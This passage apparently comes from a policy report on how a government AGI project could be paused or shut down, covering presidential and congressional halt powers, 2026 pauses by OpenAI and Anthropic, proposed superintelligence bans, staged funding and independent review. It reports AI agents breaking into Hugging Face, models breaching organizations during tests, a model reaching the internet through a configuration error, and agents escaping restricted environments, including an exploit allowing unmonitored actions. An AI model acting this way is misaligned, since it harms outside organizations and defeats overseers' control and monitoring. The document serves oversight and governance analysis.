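| Project staff and board | Pause a training run | Minutes to hours | Congress has not created such a board |
| President | Order the project to stop work | A day | He cannot cancel its money alone |
| Contracting officer | Issue a stop-work order | A day, for up to 90 days | The contractor can claim extra costs |
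| White House budget office | Hold back money | Days | The Impoundment Control Act |
| Congress | Pass a rescission the president has proposed | Up to 45 days in session | Both chambers have to agree |
| Congress | Refuse the next appropriation | Up to a year or more | Stopgap laws keep money flowing |

The president has the strongest existing power to halt a project quickly. Nixon's officials ended the Manned Orbiting Laboratory 24 days after its defenders made their case to him. The law on withholding funds would probably not prevent an emergency pause, since it allows a president to defer spending to provide for contingencies. Nobody has tested that reading on an AI project, however. The greater difficulty is that the president would probably be the project's sponsor. If he wanted to continue it, Congress would have to stop him, and it could rarely do so within weeks.

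### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. The dates and lengths below come from the companies' announcements.

| Company | What it paused | What had happened | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Two weeks; its largest planned training run waited until 28 August |
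| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days, until 1 October |

The Hugging Face attack was the most serious of these incidents. METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety work. OpenAI later said that its researchers' recorded working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with much of the growth after the incident.

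Before ending the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws and found no easy escape route that its monitors would miss. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had separately found an exploit that could have let an agent take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

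The pauses show that developers can stop valuable work within days, even while competitors continue. In each case, developers paused after their own models had escaped control in some way, not because a forecast or test score had crossed a limit. The pauses are therefore weak support for rules like Hastings-Woodhouse's, which are supposed to work before anything goes wrong.

The three companies' delays are also poor evidence about ending a state program. The companies always intended to resume, and they decided for themselves when it was safe to do so. Executives could halt the work without asking a legislature, kept paying their staff, and still had customers for their existing models. Ending a state project would mean taking away its money and jobs for good, usually against the wishes of the officials who ran it.

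The pauses had little visible effect on the overall pace. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in the period up to October, and Infobae points out that the finding came after the company's chief executive had called for a slowdown.

### Ending one project would not end the technology

If Congress closed a state AGI project, companies could hire its researchers and use its chips. Berg and Ho estimate that a national project would bring forward the growth in computing power by about two years, with about one of those years coming from pooling existing chips. Breaking up the project might therefore slow development by a similar amount, but only if its methods and models did not spread.

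Some members of Congress want to halt the technology itself. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) says the House bill would forbid training advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The bill would generally cover any system trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, about half of what Berg and Ho say GPT-4 needed. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

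Neither bill had become law by early November. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to make a pause a priority on their first day in control of Congress, but President Trump has ruled out mandatory licensing for new models. He could veto such a bill, and an American law would not bind developers in China.

### How to keep a halt possible

Congress could bar the project from spending any money after a fixed date unless a new law allowed it. Ending only the project's authorization might not stop it. The ban would have to exclude automatic extensions in stopgap laws. Supporters would then need a majority in Congress to continue the project, whereas Carter could not stop Clinch River until Congress acted. But expiry dates do not stop programs that security agencies value. Congress renewed Section 702, a law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad, in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

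Congress could fund the project in stages, paying for research first and holding back the money for a giant data center, because a program gains most of its defenders during construction. Later payments could depend on how much computing power the project used. Companies' safety policies offer a rough guide to how often reviews should happen. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI promised new risk tests for every twofold increase in effective computing power, Anthropic for every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind for every sixfold increase. The training run that Berg and Ho describe would be about 500 times larger than the biggest run before July 2025, which would require about nine reviews under OpenAI's rule and three or four under Google DeepMind's. Congress could not let one chamber or committee block each payment, because the Supreme Court ruled out that kind of veto in 1983. It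 would have to give the decision to a board or pass a new law each time.

The Nunn-McCurdy rule lets the department that wants a program certify that it should continue. An AGI project would need its cost and safety reviewed by people who did not answer to its managers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical staff, because GAO and ordinary inspectors general probably lack the expertise.

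METR's work at Anthropic shows why reviewers would need a legal right to see and report evidence. Mother Jones notes that such groups depend on company policy for access, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. A state project could also keep some evidence secret, but its reviewers should at least be able to show it to Congress. Their findings would also need to have more influence than the independent warning about the Future Imagery Architecture satellites had.

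If China agreed to stop and American inspectors could check that it had, the project's backers would find it harder to argue that China would continue. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national laboratory such as Sandia to develop ways of checking, for example by measuring the electricity that data centers use or building controls into AI chips. The laboratory could work outside the secret part of the project, which would let it cooperate with other countries. It would have to start early, since governments are unlikely to invent reliable inspections during a crisis.

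Very large training runs would be the easiest to check because they need so many chips and so much power. Inspectors would have more trouble if a country split the work among many smaller sites. Inspectors also could not prove that a government had deleted every copy of a finished model, so an agreement would be more useful if the two countries reached it before either trained the model they feared.
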